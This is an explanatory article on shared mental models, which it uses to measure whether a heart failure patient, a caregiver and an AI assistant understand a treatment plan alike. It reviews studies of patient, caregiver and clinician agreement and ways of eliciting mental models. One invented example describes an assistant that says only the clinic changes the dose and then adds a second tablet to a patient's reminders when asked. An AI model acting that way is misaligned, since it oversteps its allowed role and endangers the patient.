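# Shared mental models as a measure of whether patients, caregivers and an AI assistant understand a treatment plan alike

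## What shared mental models are and why a treatment plan needs them

A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain it and predict what it will do. Team members share a mental model to the degree that they hold similar mental models of their task and of one another. The concept comes from research on team training, and psychologists have since measured it in combat units, flight simulators and business games.

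A treatment plan for a chronic disease also involves several people. The patient carries out most of it at home, often with help from a relative (the caregiver). Either of them may now ask an AI assistant about it, using a program such as ChatGPT that answers in ordinary language and can also draft messages or set reminders. Any of the three can misunderstand the plan or understand it differently from the others. The measures that psychologists built for teams might show where this happens. Nobody appears to have used them on a patient, a caregiver and an AI assistant together, so their usefulness here is inferred from research on other kinds of team.

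In an invented example, a 74-year-old man has heart failure, which means his heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in his legs and lungs. Every morning he weighs himself and takes a diuretic, a "water pill" that makes the kidneys shed fluid. If he gains two kilograms in three days, he is supposed to call the heart failure nurse, because a gain that fast is usually water. Only the clinic changes the dose. His daughter lives across town, fills his pill box on Sundays and comes to appointments when she can. They use the same AI assistant, which gives him his morning reminders and answers her questions about side effects and food labels.

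### From one person's knowledge to a team's

Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality in the mind, according to the review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), and Philip Johnson-Laird popularized the term "mental model" in the 1980s. Team researchers tend to quote Rouse and Morris's 1986 definition of a mental model as whatever lets people describe what a system is for, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what it will do next. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, include a disease among the things a person can have a mental model of.

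Mental models leave a lot out, and a wrong one can work well for years. The psychologist Donald Norman described people who press the "clear" key on a calculator many more times than they need to, a harmless habit that always seems to work. The father in the example might believe that his water pill is for blood pressure. He takes it every morning, so a pill count would show nothing wrong. Then one morning his blood pressure is good, and he skips the pill. His behaviour was right until his model gave the wrong prediction in a new situation, which is a reason to ask about the model as well as count the pills.

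In 1990 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse extended the idea from individuals to teams. They wanted to explain why expert crews "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate", as Cannon-Bowers and Salas later put it (quoted in DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*). They proposed that each member carries a model of the job and of the colleagues doing it. Someone who can predict what a colleague will need next can supply it without being asked, and if everyone's predictions come from similar models, their actions fit together.

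Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, describe older evidence from a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews in training. Each airman took a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven other crew members, and those who scored higher also got better ratings for their performance as crews. Stout and colleagues call this indirect support, which seems right, because the exam tested whether each man knew the others' jobs but did not compare the men's models with one another. Good crews may also simply learn more about each other's work.

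### Four models, later two

In *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) proposed four mental models that the members of a team should hold in common, each covering a different subject. All four have counterparts in the care of a chronic disease.

| Model | What it covers | In the heart failure plan | Later grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The tools and how they work | The scale reads low on carpet; reminders stop when the phone is off | Taskwork |
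| Task | Procedures, conditions, and what to do when something changes | Two kilograms in three days means a call to the nurse | Taskwork |
| Team interaction | Who is responsible for what, and who tells whom | The daughter fills the pill box; only the clinic changes a dose | Teamwork |
| Team | What the others know, what they are good and bad at, how they tend to behave | The father plays down his breathlessness on the phone | Teamwork |

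The last column comes from *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner, Goodwin and colleagues, 2000), in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew simulated combat missions. The study separated their models of the task from their models of the team, and most later work uses the same two types. A taskwork model is an understanding of the job itself, here the treatment, and a teamwork model is an understanding of who does what and how the parties communicate. When Lim and Klein questioned Singaporean soldiers, a typical taskwork statement was about routine maintenance of weapons in the field, and a typical teamwork statement was that team members trust each other.

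Two categories are coarser than four, but the distinction they keep is the one most likely to cause a family problems. Suppose father and daughter both know the two-kilogram rule perfectly. He assumes she watches the numbers and will ring the nurse, while she assumes he rings the nurse himself. Their taskwork models match and are correct, but nobody rings the nurse. Both would still get full marks on a quiz about heart failure, the obvious test for a clinic to hand out.

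The AI assistant does not fit neatly into this scheme because it is both a piece of equipment and something that does part of the work. The second role matters more for a treatment plan. The family needs to know whether the assistant can send a message to the clinic or only draft one for somebody to send, and whether it keeps last month's conversation. These are facts that the family cannot negotiate. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* makes the general point that when an AI's behaviour is fixed, its human teammates have to adopt the correct expectations of it. If the daughter believes that the assistant forwards her father's weights to the nurse, and it does not, her teamwork model contains an error that could be as dangerous as a wrong dose.

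### Agreeing and being right

A party is a patient, caregiver, clinician or AI assistant whose understanding of the plan is measured. Convergence, which many researchers call similarity, is how similar two parties' models are, whether or not either is right. Accuracy is how similar one party's model is to a reference model, the version of the plan treated as correct for scoring, which usually comes from clinicians.

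People can agree about a treatment plan and still be wrong. If father and daughter both think that he can skip the water pill on days when his ankles look normal, they have a shared error, a mistaken belief about the plan that two or more parties hold. Lim and Klein explain that team members who share a mistaken view of their priorities have little to disagree about, so they work smoothly toward the wrong goal. If only the daughter held the belief, the two of them would probably argue about it, and one of them might ring the clinic to check.

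For some parts of a plan, though, convergence is enough. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* gives the example of passing on the right in a hallway, where either side would work as long as everyone picks the same one. Similarly, the family can record the daily weight in either a notebook or an app, but if he uses the notebook and she checks the app, a week of rising weights can go unread. The dose, however, has a right answer, and it doesn't help if the family agrees on a wrong one.

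Researchers disagree about whether accuracy belongs in the concept of a shared mental model. In *Shared mental models*, Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011) define sharing purely by whether two models give the same answers, because accuracy can be assessed without comparing teammates with each other. This definition suits the word "shared", but it would be a poor guide to a treatment plan on its own, since a family could score perfectly by agreeing to stop a medication the plan requires. It is sensible to keep the narrow definition and measure accuracy separately.

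### Sharing does not mean knowing the same things

People who work together need a shared understanding of the points where one person's work depends on another's. They don't need to know everything the others know, and nobody in the field argues that a caregiver should know as much as a cardiologist. Stout and colleagues use the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the radar scope lacks a crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it.

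The daughter, too, can do her part without knowing how a diuretic acts on the kidney or why a blood test might lead the nurse to halve the dose. But she has to know that the nurse is the one who changes the dose, and that she must refill the box when it changes.

Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, in *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork*, propose that designers of teams that include software agents specify for each team how much knowledge its members should share, which knowledge, and among whom. One of their criteria is that a minimum number of members should hold each critical piece of information, so that the team doesn't lose it when somebody drops out. For the two-kilogram rule, that minimum might be two people, in case the father is too unwell one morning to think about it. Harbers and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier literature that too much similarity can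 lead to groupthink, where members stop examining each other's ideas. An AI assistant could make this worse if it mostly repeats what the daughter has typed into it, because the family might not notice that they aren't getting a second opinion.

Shared mental models are distinct from transactive memory and team situation awareness. Transactive memory means that members hold different knowledge and know who has what, as when the daughter can't judge a safe dose but knows that the nurse can. Team situation awareness is a shared grasp of the current situation, for instance that the father's weight has gone up by a kilogram and a half since Monday. A mental model lasts, while situation awareness has to be renewed constantly, and a team can have a shared mental model without situation awareness. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 presumably knew what an autopilot does, but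 they became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, failed to notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the Everglades.

### Why a family and an AI assistant count as a team

In the definition Stout and colleagues use, a team is two or more people who depend on one another while working toward a common goal, have assigned roles, and are members for a limited time. A family with a chatbot only partly fits this definition, because the chatbot isn't a person and in most families nobody assigned the roles. The daughter, for example, fills the pill box because she once offered to. But Stout and colleagues also say that interaction and interdependence are what make a group a team, and the family easily has both.

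Suppose the nurse phones the father on Tuesday after a blood test and halves his diuretic dose. He writes the new dose on an envelope. On Sunday the daughter fills the pill box from the list that the clinic printed in March. She asks the assistant to check her work against that list, and it confirms that everything matches. The daughter and the assistant now agree on the old dose, and the father's only record of the correct one is the envelope. Each of them acted reasonably on the documents they had, but they acted at different times, and the assistant had no access to the phone call.

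Theorists expect shared models to help most when a team, such as a cockpit crew, has no time to talk. The father and daughter had plenty of time and could have sorted this out in a minute, but they had no sign that there was anything to discuss. Shared models probably matter for much the same reason in both settings, since people in both act on predictions of what the others are doing. However, the research on crews does not establish this for families.

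Caregivers already work this way. *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* (Schoening and Cotliar, 2026) gives a first-hand account. Over a few weeks, back pain took Schoening's husband from playing a three-day golf tournament to being unable to walk. His MRI report appeared on the patient portal in language neither of them could follow, so she removed his name, pasted the text into ChatGPT and asked what it meant. From the answers, the couple learned that he probably needed surgery and should see a neurosurgeon. She then asked about two possible operations. Later, she collected material from two portals and her own notes, had ChatGPT condense it to one page, put his name back in, and sent the page to his primary care doctor, two physical therapists, the insurer, a hospital nurse and the surgeon.

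This was an acute illness, between a scan and a consultation, so there was no long-running plan to follow. But the way information moved between the parties is still relevant to treatment plans. ChatGPT had only the text that Schoening chose to paste, and the surgeon's office received a page that ChatGPT had composed from her selection. The couple got their first idea of what was wrong from the chatbot, before any specialist had spoken to them. If someone had then compared the wife's mental model with ChatGPT's, the two would very likely have matched, but the match would have been little evidence of accuracy because one had come from the other.

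To check for errors, Schoening put the same question about the MRI to Claude, a rival assistant, to see whether the answers were similar. The article also advises readers to confirm what an AI tells them with trusted websites and a health professional. Two chatbots that agree have converged, but they may well share a mistake because both learned from large amounts of public text. A clinician who knows the patient is a stronger check because they are much closer to a reference model. Schoening and Cotliar report that the family felt better prepared, and Schoening believes the summary sped up the surgery. That is the judgement of one caregiver, who also works in patient advocacy and AI. Nobody put the same questions to the husband, ChatGPT and the surgeon to see whether their answers matched.

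### What "the AI's understanding" means

Asking all three those questions requires a definition of ChatGPT's mental model. Here, an AI assistant's mental model means the pattern in its answers and actions concerning the plan, with no claim about inner experience. This treats machines much as we treat people, since nobody can inspect a daughter's mental model either. Norman distinguished between the model in a user's head and the researcher's model of that model, and only the second is ever written down. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, most authors think it best to measure mental models by the expectations they produce, whatever form the knowledge takes, because these expectations help a team perform. Jonker and colleagues based their definition on questions and answers so that it would apply to both humans and software agents.

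Actions belong in the definition because they can contradict the answers. For example, the assistant might correctly say that only the clinic changes the dose. Later, when the father mentions that he feels puffy and asks it to update his reminders, it adds a second tablet. Someone who had only asked the assistant questions would have wrongly concluded that it understood the plan.

It is also unclear how many assistants the family has. Father and daughter use the same product, but his conversation includes the phone call about the new dose (if he thought to mention it) and hers includes the list from March, so the assistant would answer a question about the diuretic differently in each. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* raises a similar difficulty about linked software agents, which an analyst can treat as several teammates or as one distributed teammate. For a treatment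 plan, it is safer to count each conversation, together with its documents, as a separate party until someone has checked that they agree.

According to the same review, written before chatbots were in common use, an AI could not easily fill in a rating scale or be interviewed. Today's assistants will do both on request, but it is harder to know whether they would give the same answers if asked again the next day.

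## How far patients, caregivers and clinicians agree before an AI is involved

Patients, caregivers and clinicians often understand a treatment differently even without an AI. If a patient's daughter and an AI assistant gave the same answer to seven out of ten questions about his treatment plan, it would be hard to judge that result without knowing how often she would agree with her father, or how often he would agree with his nurse. The nearest thing to a human baseline comes from health researchers who, for more than twenty years, have asked two people the same questions separately and compared their answers, mostly without using the term "shared mental model".

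### The Theory of Dyadic Illness Management

Most studies of how people manage an illness at home cover only the patient or only the caregiver. Lyons and Lee (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Illness Management*, treat the two as a unit, or dyad. In their theory, patient and caregiver each appraise the illness, judging such things as how bad the symptoms are and what the care should achieve. Lyons and Lee expect that the closer these appraisals are, the better the two will manage the illness together, and that better management will improve the health of both. Health also affects appraisal in turn. A caregiver who becomes depressed, for instance, may judge the patient's symptoms differently and have less energy to help.

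If the father rates his breathlessness at two out of ten and his daughter rates it at six, the theory focuses on the size and direction of the gap rather than on who is right, because Lyons and Lee hold that neither member of a dyad is the "gold standard". Most of the studies they reviewed found moderate gaps of this kind, usually with the caregiver rating the symptoms worse than the patient did. Such a gap could cause trouble here because the father may see no reason to ring anyone, and his daughter may not understand why he hasn't.

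The theory leaves out accuracy, as does Jonker and colleagues' definition of sharing. That works for the father's breathlessness, which only he can feel, and for his wishes about his own care, but not for his dose. Appraisal is also narrower than a mental model, since two people can agree that he is very breathless and still disagree about the cause or the remedy.

The theory also doesn't require father and daughter to do equal shares of the work. Lyons and Lee describe a range from one person doing everything to both taking part, and they expect more collaboration to be better for health even when the contributions are unequal. They also warn that the average dyad is "both fictitious and meaningless" as a guide to care, a caution that applies to any baseline drawn from hundreds of families. Lyons (2026), in *Taking Care of Us*, counts more than 400 citations of the theory and mentions a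 recent pilot of a programme for couples that draws on it.

### Cohen's kappa

Studies of agreement usually report a percentage, and many add Cohen's kappa, which corrects the percentage for agreement expected by chance. Suppose a patient and his daughter each read twenty short descriptions of how he might feel one morning and decide separately whether to ring the nurse or wait.

| | Daughter: ring | Daughter: wait | Total |
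|---|---|---|---|
| Father: ring | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Father: wait | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 cases, or 70%. But both of them choose "wait" more often than "ring", so they would often match even if they never read the descriptions. He says "ring" 30% of the time and she says it 40% of the time. Two people answering at random at those rates would both say "ring" in 12% of cases (0.3 × 0.4) and both say "wait" in 42% (0.7 × 0.6), so chance alone would produce 54% agreement. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

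kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. Studies label the same value differently. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) uses a scale on which 0.35 is "fair", but the same value is "poor" on the scale in *Treatment needs of dementia with Lewy bodies* (Hashimoto, Manabe and colleagues, 2022).

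Kappa can also be very low when people agree about nearly everything. Martins and colleagues asked patients and their relatives whether the patient would want effective painkillers near the end of life. In one group, 28 of 29 pairs matched, yet kappa was 0 because almost everyone had said yes, so chance alone would have produced the same agreement. In the other group, everyone had said yes, and kappa had no value because the formula divides zero by zero. Parts of a treatment plan can cause the same problem. If every family knows that the water pill is taken in the morning, the plain percentage of agreement is the figure to use for that question.

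### Patients and the relatives who help them

Martins and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the palliative care service of a Portuguese hospital to test whether a conversation with a doctor helps relatives predict what a patient would want. Each patient filled in an advance directive, a form recording which treatments they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves, and a relative separately filled in the same form on the patient's behalf. A doctor then discussed the patient's answers with 29 of the pairs for 40 to 50 minutes, and spent the same time on the patient's symptoms with the other 29. A month later the relatives filled in the form again. The kappas for five of the twelve questions were as follows.

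| Question | Discussion of the form: before → after | Discussion of symptoms: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Resuscitation | 0.37 → 0.61 | 0.16 → 0.19 |
| Machines to support vital organs | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
| Artificial feeding and hydration | 0.15 → 0.50 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| Blood transfusion | 0.37 → 0.55 | 0.10 → −0.22 |
| Spiritual assistance | 0.34 → 0.87 | −0.18 → 0.28 |

The percentage of matching pairs rose on eight of the twelve questions after the discussion of the form, and on three in the comparison group. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that the discussion improved agreement. The kappas are also very imprecise because there were so few pairs. For example, the kappa of 0.61 for resuscitation has a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.91.

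The first round of answers is a more useful baseline. No kappa in either group was above 0.37, although the patients had chosen these relatives to speak for them. Martins and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which surrogates got the patient's preferences wrong about a third of the time. This kind of study uses the patient's own answers as the reference model, since nobody else can say what he wants. Whether he then receives the care he wanted is a separate measurement. A daughter could know every detail of her father's heart failure plan and still guess wrongly about whether he wants resuscitation.

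Locatelli, Vellone and colleagues (2025), in *Profiles of Dyadic Self-care Congruence and Patient Symptom Burden in Heart Failure*, analysed questionnaires that 510 Italian heart failure patients and their caregivers had answered separately. The patients' answers gave a score from 0 to 100 for how well they looked after themselves day to day, and the caregivers' answers gave a score for how much they contributed. A statistical model sorted the pairs into three groups. The two scores were similar in 76% of pairs, the caregiver's was much higher in 17%, and the patient's was much higher in 7%.

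Symptoms were worst in the group where the caregiver did more, averaging 36 on a scale that runs to 90, compared with 30 in the matching group and 27 where the patient did more. The matching pairs therefore didn't have the mildest symptoms, although the gap between 30 and 27 could easily be chance. Patients whose caregivers did more also had more other illnesses, so most likely the caregivers had taken over because the patients were too sick to manage. Some difference in symptoms between the groups is also unsurprising because the model used symptom scores to form them.

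The matching pairs also had low scores for everyday care, such as taking medicines and watching for symptoms. Patients averaged 46 out of 100 and caregivers 52. Low scores were expected because the original trial had recruited only patients with poor self-care, but they show that two people can match while neither does very much. The scores are also based on reported behaviour, so a father and daughter could divide the work evenly and still disagree about what a weight gain of two kilograms means.

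For *Exploring the Influence of Contextual Factors and the Caregiving Process* (2024), Oliver, Hetland and colleagues interviewed patients and their caregivers separately, a week after the patients left hospital following a flare-up of heart failure. Both answered seven questions about diet, medicines, exercise and symptoms. The researchers found agreement about following the treatment and about the hours of care, but with only twelve pairs, they could only describe these families.

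### When the doctor answers too

Hashimoto and colleagues questioned 263 patients in Japan with dementia with Lewy bodies, their caregivers and their 38 doctors, who were all experts in the disease. It can cause hallucinations, stiff and slow movement, disturbed sleep and constipation as well as memory loss, and a drug that helps with one symptom may worsen another, so doctors need to know which symptoms matter most to the family. Patients and caregivers each named the symptom that distressed them most. The doctors tried to identify both answers, and the caregivers also guessed the patient's. The researchers divided the symptoms into seven groups and checked whether the answers fell into the same group.

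| Who was compared | Whose distress | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and caregiver | Patient's | 65.7% | 0.56 |
| Patient and doctor | Patient's | 46.9% | 0.31 |
| Caregiver and doctor | Caregiver's | 50.8% | 0.34 |

Doctors were best at identifying a patient's worst problem when they could see it. They were right in 34 of 46 cases when the problem was with movement, but in only 5 of 35 when it was in the group that includes constipation and dizziness, even though constipation was the patients' second most common complaint. Some patients may not have mentioned their worst symptom to the doctor. Doctors misidentified it for 16 of the 20 patients who had not told their family about it.

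These percentages exclude about four in ten patients, who gave no usable answer, most often because they chose several symptoms when the form asked for one. Caregivers also helped some patients fill in the form. These pairs matched less often than pairs without help (60% against 71%), even though help should have inflated their agreement. The difference could be due to chance.

An AI assistant that agreed with half of these patients would do about as well as their specialists. That comparison applies only to this question, because the percentage depends heavily on what the researchers ask and how many answers they allow. Judging the daughter's agreement with the assistant would therefore require asking the father and the nurse the same questions in the same format.

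### Two accounts of one plan

Patients are the ones to say which symptom is worst, but a clinician decides what goes into a treatment plan, so researchers can score the patient's account of the plan against the clinician's. In *Analysis of Patient-Physician Concordance in the Understanding of Chemotherapy Treatment Plans*, Almalki, Absi and colleagues (2020) interviewed 151 patients at a Saudi cancer centre within a day of their agreeing to chemotherapy, and separately interviewed their 20 oncologists. Only 20 of the patients matched their doctor on everything, and none of the 37 patients over 60 did.

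The patients knew what illness they had better than they knew what was going to happen. While 82% named their type of cancer correctly and 68% knew the goal of the treatment, such as cure or relief, only 31% knew how long it would last, and 21% could name the three most important side effects that the doctor had explained to them. If the same is true of heart failure, a clinic that asked the father only to name his illness would get a misleadingly good result.

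Almalki and colleagues cite similar findings from the United States. Hospital patients at the Mayo Clinic disagreed with their doctors about diagnoses, planned tests, medicines and the date they would go home. In Columbus, Ohio, only a quarter of 135 patients contacted two to six weeks after leaving hospital knew the common side effects of all their medicines. *Factors associated with patients' understanding of their management plan in Tshwane clinics* (Fernandez, Rossouw and colleagues, 2014) found that about a third of 447 patients at outpatient clinics in the South African district were wrong about whether their treatment included a change in diet or lifestyle. Patients were more likely to understand the plan if they had seen the same clinician at least three times, or if they and the clinician spoke the same or a similar language.

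Diabetes is a better comparison for the father's situation, because patients have to manage it at home for years. Heisler, Vijan and colleagues (2003), in *When do patients and their physicians agree on diabetes treatment goals*, surveyed 127 patients and their own doctors about their top three treatment goals and top three strategies for reaching them. Every kappa was below 0.40. A University of Michigan report describes a larger survey of 92 doctors and nearly 1,200 patients with diabetes and high blood pressure. In 28% of pairs, the doctor's top three priorities did not include the patient's top priority. Patients and doctors can disagree like this even when both understand the plan. For example, a patient may care most about a painful knee while the doctor cares most about blood pressure.

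These studies mostly concern taskwork, the treatment itself. *Shared Mental Models of Provider Roles in Cancer Survivorship Care* (Hebdon, Fahnestock and McComb, 2015) covers teamwork. It reviews 22 American studies and, unusually for this field, uses the idea of shared mental models. Cancer survivors and oncologists generally thought that the oncologist should lead follow-up care. Primary care doctors were divided, and in one of the studies only 10% thought they should take full responsibility for watching for a recurrence. The review compares the views of groups, so it doesn't show how often a particular patient and her own doctor disagree. Still, these divided views could lead each doctor to expect the other to arrange a check-up.

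### Actual and perceived agreement

The figures so far measure actual agreement by comparing two parties' answers. Perceived agreement is what one person reports when asked whether they agree with someone else. It is easier to measure because it takes only one person and a few questions. Researchers who study work teams also use questionnaires of this kind.

Parents and doctors can believe they share an understanding of a child's plan when they don't. Researchers asked parents of hospitalised children and the doctors on the night shift to describe each child's plan, and found that 45% of 257 pairs lacked a shared understanding. Yet parents believed they shared one in 86% of cases, and doctors in 73%. At least three in ten parents therefore believed they shared an understanding with the doctor when they didn't.

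Estimates of agreement also depend on who is asked. Nearly one in six parents reported a miscommunication during their child's hospital stay, while doctors reported far fewer, according to *Parent-Provider Miscommunications in Hospitalized Children*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Almalki and colleagues cite research in which doctors believed that 89% of their patients understood the possible side effects of their medicines when they left hospital, but only 57% of the patients thought they did.

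Perceived agreement predicts some outcomes. In *US military veterans' perceived concordance with their providers regarding persistent physical symptoms*, Phillips, Lesnewich and colleagues (2025) studied 230 veterans with Gulf War illness, a lasting mixture of symptoms such as pain and fatigue that no other diagnosis explains. After a medical visit, the veterans rated six statements, for instance that they and the clinician agreed on the cause of the illness. The average total was 21, on a scale from 6 to 30. The researchers did not ask the clinicians the same questions. They surveyed the veterans again after a week, a month and six months.

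Veterans who perceived more agreement were more satisfied with their care at all three follow-ups. They also reported following their care plans slightly better. Each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with an increase of 0.03 points on an adherence scale from 1 to 6, so veterans with the highest and lowest possible agreement scores would differ in adherence by only about 0.7 points. Perceived agreement was not related to disability. The veterans reported all of these measures themselves, and someone who likes a clinician may answer every question generously.

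Measuring perceived agreement would not have caught the pill box mistake. On the Sunday when the daughter filled the box from the old list, she would have said that she and her father agreed about the dose, and he would probably have said the same.

### Whether pairs who agree do better

Almalki and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues both measured agreement at one point in time and did not track how patients fared afterwards. Martins and colleagues tried to increase agreement but did not test whether patients then received care closer to their wishes. These studies therefore do not show whether agreement benefits patients.

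A few other studies do link agreement to how patients and caregivers are doing. In the diabetes study, patients who agreed more with their doctors felt more confident about managing the disease and rated their own management more highly. Heisler and colleagues adjusted for several other patient characteristics, but patients with more education and more faith in their treatment were also more likely to agree. Uchmanowicz, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Heart Failure Care*, reviewed 15 studies of heart failure patients and their caregivers and report that pairs who agreed about who does which tasks had fewer psychological and social problems and more involved caregivers.

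Lyons and Lee (2020), in *The Association of Dyadic Symptom Appraisal With Physical and Mental Health*, followed 109 patients with lung cancer and their family caregivers for a year. Pairs whose views of the patient's symptoms diverged over time reported worse overall health, according to Boston College's *On the Same Page*. Following the pairs for a year is better than asking them once, but it doesn't settle whether the diverging views or the worse health came first. Worsening health could make it harder for a pair to agree on the symptoms, and Lyons and Lee's own theory includes that feedback.

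*HbA1c as a shared treatment goal in type 2 diabetes*, a later analysis of a trial with patients whose diabetes was poorly controlled, found no significant association between sharing an HbA1c target with the doctor and reaching it. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over the previous few months. One reason for the result may be that, as the paper points out, the number is an abstraction that patients find hard to connect with their lives. The same could happen if the clinic gave the father a target weight. He and his daughter might both know that he should stay under 80 kilograms but have different ideas of what to do if he reaches 82.

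## Choosing the concepts and questioning the patient and the caregiver

To find out what a family would do about a sudden weight gain, a nurse or researcher has to ask about the actions in the plan and the signs that should prompt them. Team researchers decide what to ask through task analysis, listing the decisions and actions a job requires before they write any questions. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) assume that every method of elicitation, or drawing out a person's mental model, starts from such a list.

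### From the plan to six concepts

Task analysis is fairly easy for a computer game. *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (Resick, Murase and colleagues, 2010) studied teams playing SimCity, in which players run a city. The researchers read the guide book, played the game and interviewed people who knew it, then identified ten key decisions, such as cutting taxes or building hospitals.

Choosing concepts for a treatment plan is harder because the clinic's leaflet leaves out much of what happens at home. Mickelson, Unertl and Holden (2016), in *Medication Management*, interviewed and observed 61 older people with heart failure around Nashville, along with about 30 of their caregivers. The patients took 17 medicines on average. They also had to work out what new symptoms meant, notice when something was going wrong, and coordinate with relatives and several clinicians. One 85-year-old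 man was reassured to know he could borrow tablets from his sister. Another family kept using an old medication list because it had handwritten notes on what each drug was for. A leaflet wouldn't include details like these, so the analysis should include at least one conversation about an ordinary day.

From here on, the example is a second invented family. A 78-year-old woman has heart failure, and her daughter, who lives nearby, shops and cooks for her. Both use the same AI assistant. Under her plan, the mother weighs herself every morning, takes one water tablet, keeps her salt low and avoids ibuprofen. If she gains two kilograms in three days, or her ankles swell more than usual, she or her daughter calls the heart failure nurse. The family may not change the tablet dose themselves.

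A full list of the concepts in this plan might have twenty entries, including the chemical name of the tablet, the date of the next blood test and how strongly the patient's heart pumps. The nurse can cut the list to six by keeping only those where a misunderstanding would change what someone does. The nurse can leave out how strongly the heart pumps because nobody at home acts on it, and the date of the blood test if the clinic phones to remind the patient.

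| Concept | A possible misunderstanding | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Morning weight | It shows whether she is eating too much | She eats less after a sudden gain and tells nobody |
| Water tablet | An extra one is harmless on a puffy day | She takes two |
| Salt | Only salt from the shaker counts | Her daughter serves tinned soup |
| Ibuprofen | An anti-inflammatory brings swelling down | She takes it for her ankles |
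| Swollen ankles | They come with age | She puts her feet up and waits |
| Call to the nurse | It is for emergencies | Nobody calls until she is breathless |

Ibuprofen makes the kidneys hold on to salt and water, which is dangerous in heart failure. Taking it is an easy mistake, because swollen ankles look like something an anti-inflammatory would help.

Some of these errors resemble ones that patients make. *Human-Centered Design of a Digital Health Tool to Promote Effective Self-care* summarises a systematic review by Clark and colleagues, in which patients blamed symptoms of heart failure on their age, their medicines or other illnesses, and poorly understood how signs and symptoms were linked. A quiz on separate facts could easily miss this lack of understanding, because the mother might know that her ankles are swollen and her weight is up without realising that both come from the same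 fluid.

Borrowing a list of concepts from another study would be risky. In *Trajectories of self-care and task execution abilities among older patients*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested heart failure patients in China on six tasks, including adjusting the diuretic dose when symptoms or weight changed. Adjusting the dose this way would be a serious mistake under the mother's plan. General guides also need to be checked against her plan, including the heart failure booklet for patients and families in the European Society of Cardiology's *Patient Versions of 2026 ESC Guidelines* (2026).

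Giving everyone the same six concepts makes their answers comparable. If people supply their own, a researcher has to decide afterwards whether "puffy feet" and "swollen ankles" mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* points out that this takes a lot of work and lets the researcher's own views influence the result. Some researchers therefore collect concepts from interviews or earlier literature and give every participant the same set. But a fixed set can't reveal anything that nobody thought to include. If the mother were borrowing tablets from a neighbour, questions about these six concepts probably wouldn't bring it up, but an open question at the start might.

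### Asking how the concepts connect

The most direct way to find out how someone connects the concepts is to show them every pair and ask how closely the two are related. With n concepts there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each concept pairs with the n−1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting salt and ibuprofen again as ibuprofen and salt. Six concepts make 15 pairs, the ten decisions in SimCity make 45, and fourteen concepts would make 91. At twenty seconds a pair, six concepts take five minutes and fourteen take half an hour. Half an hour is a long time for someone who is short of breath, which is a good reason to limit the list strictly.

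The choice of scale can hide a disagreement. Resick and colleagues used a scale from 1 (totally unrelated) to 7 (strongly related). Suppose the daughter knows that ibuprofen can make her mother's ankles swell, while the mother thinks it brings the swelling down. Both might rate the pair at 6 and appear to agree perfectly. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) describes a scale that avoids this problem. It runs from −4, where more of one thing requires less of the other, to 4, where more of one requires more of the other. On that scale the daughter might answer 3 and the mother −3.

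A scale with a direction works well for weight and swelling, but the question needs rewording for actions. "Do swollen ankles make it more or less necessary to call the nurse?" is easier to answer than a request to rate "swollen ankles" against "call to the nurse". Even then, a rating doesn't show the reason behind it. The mother might rate salt and ibuprofen as closely related only because both are on her list of things to avoid.

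Concept maps make the reasons easier to see. The person arranges the concepts on paper or a screen and links them, and labelled arrows can show direction and sequence. An arrow from "ibuprofen" to "swollen ankles" labelled "helps" would reveal the mother's error. Mapping also takes fewer judgements than rating all 15 pairs, because she draws only the links she thinks of. But a missing arrow is ambiguous, since she may believe there is no link or may never have considered one. She also has to learn what the arrows mean and be well enough to sit at a table, so mapping is a poor choice when she feels unwell.

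In cognitive mapping, the patient talks freely and researchers build the map from her words. This is easy for the patient, but building the map is slow. Van Rensburg and colleagues count it as an advantage that the researcher has less influence over which concepts appear. Some influence remains, because someone still has to decide what the patient's words mean and which of them belong together.

### Asking who does what and what matters most

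Card sorting is better than concept ratings for questions about teamwork. Ratings of these six concepts would not show, for example, who the mother expects to call the nurse. In card sorting, the person sorts cards into piles, using either their own categories (an open sort) or categories the researcher has set (a closed sort). *Applying after-action reviews to child and family teams* sets out a plan to use card sorting to ask members of child welfare teams about one another's roles, responsibilities and goals. In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, staff sorted 20 surgical tasks by order and by who was responsible.

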